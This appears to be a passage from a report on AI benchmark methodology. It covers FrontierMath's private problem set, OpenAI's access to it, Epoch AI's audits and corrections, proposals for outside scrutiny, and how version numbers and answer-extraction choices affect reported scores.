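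**FrontierMath** keeps all but 12 of its problems private, but OpenAI has had privileged access from the start. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for the first 300 problems, owns them, and can see both the questions and the solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it gets only the questions. OpenAI has agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the result, but can't show the problems to others without OpenAI's permission.

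Epoch AI can use the 50 held-out problems to check whether an OpenAI model does better on problems whose solutions the company has. But a score of 80% on 50 problems has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so the check would detect only a large advantage.

### What outsiders can no longer check

Keeping a test set private protects it from contamination but also makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro because the 731 tasks, their tests and their reference solutions were public. Any other group could have done the same, and can now check OpenAI's audit. In that audit, a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. An outside team could examine the tasks that only one method flagged.

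Outsiders had no such opportunity with FrontierMath, because they could inspect only a handful of its problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version after its own audit found errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. The original 300 had been complete since February 2025, so developers published scores for more than a year on a test with errors in over a third of its problems. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all models scored higher on the new version, but their ranking stayed similar.

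In January 2026, Epoch AI found a wording mistake in one of the public problems. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but the grader marked their answers wrong because it was checking for the answer to the question the author had intended.

Private tests also require trust in whoever runs them. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4, the model's developer, xAI, paid for the work. Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish whatever it found. These disclosures are good practice, but nobody without access to the problems can repeat the test.

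A private test set seems worth these drawbacks for a benchmark that companies use to advertise their models. ERNIE's recitation of HumanEval shows how little a public score can mean, and developers have a strong incentive not to look too closely for contamination in their own training data. But private sets need more outside scrutiny than they usually get. Benchmark makers could let independent reviewers inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement, and could publish the items when they retire a version so that others can find its flaws.

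Maintainers of private test sets could also publish which items each model got right, identified only by number. Readers could then use McNemar's test to compare two models without seeing the questions. This would matter most for small sets. After the June corrections, Tier 4 of FrontierMath has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points.

A more radical solution is to use questions that nobody can answer yet. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved maths problems whose solutions a computer can check. No answers exist to leak, so the problems can be public, and anyone can verify a solution. But each problem works only once, because after one model solves it, the solution will appear on the web and in the next model's training data.

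### Version numbers in evaluation software

Scores from different versions of a test are easier to tell apart if the software that runs the test prints a version number with each score, as sacreBLEU does for translation. EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a widely used program for testing language models, includes a version number in each task's definition file. The official SWE-bench leaderboard also numbers the versions of its setup.

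The version has to specify how answers are extracted as well as which questions are used. In a footnote to its GPT-4.1 announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored about 46% on GPQA, a set of science questions, when a simple text pattern extracted the model's final answer, and about 54% when another language model extracted it. For GPT-4.1, the choice made a difference of less than one point. Two teams could therefore get the same responses from GPT-4o to the same questions but report scores about eight points apart.

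Epoch AI publishes a change log with its version numbers. In February 2026 it gave models better tools and higher limits on SWE-bench Verified, and scores improved significantly. It called the new setup version 2.0.0, retested the most important models, and removed older results from the default graph. It did not expect the three smaller updates that followed, 2.0.1 to 2.0.3, to affect scores.

Version numbers don't always show whether scores are comparable, so readers also need the changelog. On FrontierMath, the change from version 1.1.3 to 1.1.4 looks minor, but it corrected two Tier 4 problems and changed the scores of several models. In version 1.1.0, Epoch AI raised the amount of text a model could process per problem tenfold, then reran only a selection of recent, strong models. Older models kept the scores they had earned under the lower limit.

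Companies often test their own models with their own tools, as OpenAI and Anthropic did on SWE-bench Verified, so the version number of someone else's task doesn't apply to their scores. Version numbers also can't be used to detect contamination, because they are the same whether a model has memorised the test or never seen it.
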